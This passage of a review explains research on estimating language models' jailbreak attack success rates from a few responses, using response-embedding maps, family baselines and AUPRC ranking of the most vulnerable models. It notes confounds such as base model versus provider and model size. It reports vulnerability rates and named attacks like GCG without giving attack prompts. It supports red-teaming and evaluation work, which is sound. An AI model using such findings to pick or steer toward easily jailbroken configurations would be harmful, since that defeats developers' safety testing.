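The census is biased differently, because its filter favoured well-documented models and the researchers then deliberately included some unsafe ones. They say it is not a random sample, so a developer can't use its averages to estimate how much safety a typical Llama or Qwen variant loses.

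### Predicting a model's ASR from a few responses

A survey can also help evaluators test new models with fewer prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) collected responses from 82 open and closed models from 24 providers. The full test had 2,622 prompts, including 254 harmless ones, taken from the last turns of multi-turn jailbreaks. The goal was to estimate a new model's ASR from a handful of these prompts.

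Their method compares what models write, whereas Angell and colleagues compared activations. It starts by sending the same m prompts to every model. A separate embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar content get similar lists. If dⱼ is the distance between two models' lists for prompt j, then

distance between the models = √((d₁² + … + dₘ²) / m)

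For example, with two prompts whose responses are 3 and 4 units apart, the models are √(25/2), or about 3.5, units apart.

Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then assigns each model a position in an eight-dimensional space so that the distances between positions match the measured distances as closely as possible. The method places a new model near models that respond similarly and predicts its attack success rate (ASR) from theirs. In an early test, the prediction was the average ASR of the five nearest models.

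The responses to the m prompts also give a direct estimate of the new model's ASR. Helm and colleagues combined the two:

prediction = α × (ASR on the m prompts) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map)

The weight α given to the direct estimate was chosen using only models whose full attack success rate was already known. With one prompt, α averaged 17%, so the prediction relied mostly on similar models. With 50 prompts, it averaged 84%. A small α makes sense when there are few prompts because the direct estimate is then very noisy, with a standard error of up to 22 percentage points for five prompts.

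To test the method, they repeatedly split the 79 models with complete data into 50 known models and 29 to predict. Compared with the direct estimate alone, the combined prediction reduced average error by 5.2 points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with 50, so the map helps mainly when there are very few queries.

### How much a model's origin tells us

Helm and colleagues also tested a family baseline that needs no queries. It predicts that a model's ASR will equal the average ASR of the known models from the same provider, or of all known models if none come from that provider. With five queries, the combined predictor was more accurate than this baseline under both a keyword judge and an LLM judge, and under the keyword judge it was more accurate with just one query.

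Knowing who released a model is therefore less useful than having five of its responses and a library of responses from other models. However, 12 of the 24 providers have only one model in the survey. For those models, the baseline is the overall average, so the comparison probably understates how useful origin is for a model from a larger family.

Evaluators may care more about finding the most vulnerable models than about exact ASRs, so Helm and colleagues tested how well their predictions identified the quarter of models with the highest ASRs. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to the most vulnerable quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags. Flagging more models raises recall but usually lowers precision.

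Suppose two of eight models belong to the most vulnerable quarter, and a method ranks them first and third. Flagging only the top-ranked model gives a precision of 1. Finding both vulnerable models requires flagging the top three, which gives a precision of 2/3. The AUPRC is commonly calculated as the average of these two precisions, which is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.25, the share of models in the most vulnerable quarter.

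With the keyword judge, the combined predictor reached an AUPRC of 0.84 with ten queries and 0.94 with 50. The map alone reached 0.87 with 50 queries. The 0.94 is good evidence that 50 prompts can replace a test of 2,622, but ordinary testing with 50 prompts does almost as well without the map.

Harmless prompts produced maps about as useful as those from a typical category of harmful prompts. The responses may show which developer's style a model has learned, and therefore indirectly how cautious it is. Like Angell's similarity measure, this information would help less with variants of a single base model.

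### Provider and base model are not the same

The family baseline groups models by the company that released them, so it can ignore a finetuned model's actual base model. The survey lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B under DeepSeek, but *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives its base model as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the survey lists under Meta. The baseline therefore predicts the distilled model's ASR from DeepSeek's other models. It also ignores the base model of NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B.

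Helm and colleagues sorted the models into three groups by the similarity of their responses, and both of these Llama derivatives were in a group with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and Qwen3-14B. Later training may therefore affect responses more than the base model does, though the groups were not sharply separated. Part of the similarity could also come from the test, which cut responses off at 512 tokens and counted empty ones as refusals, so a reasoning model that used up its tokens before answering would have looked safe.

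Models from different providers also differ in training data, size and safety methods all at once. Even the effect of size is unclear. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families, while a survey of 63 small models found a 1.6-billion-parameter model about four times easier to attack with direct requests than a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. Among DeepSeek's distilled models, GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model started from a mathematics model and the 32-billion-parameter one from a general chat model, so size may not be the cause.

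One or two models are also too few to characterise a provider. In their controlled experiment, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of data recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two recipes ranked in the opposite order to their averages over six models each.

Random splits of the 79 models also make prediction easier than holding out whole families would. The survey includes three versions of GPT-4o, so the method can often predict one from near-copies. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using only its refusal rates on 50 random jailbreak prompts. A method based on responses might therefore work partly by detecting which models are related.

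In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues removed differences in origin by giving a single model, Gemma-3-4B-it, 100 different system prompts, such as safety rules, personas and instructions about tone. The ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, even though the weights were the same. The combined predictor reached an AUPRC of 0.73 with ten queries and 0.86 with 50, lower than for the mixed collection but far above guessing.

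The method may be useful for screening the many variants of one base model, although nobody has tested it on a collection of finetuned variants. It can't help a developer choose a base model, because it needs responses from the finished variant. To find out what the base model adds, a survey would have to verify which model each variant was finetuned from and use that model's attack success rate as the baseline.
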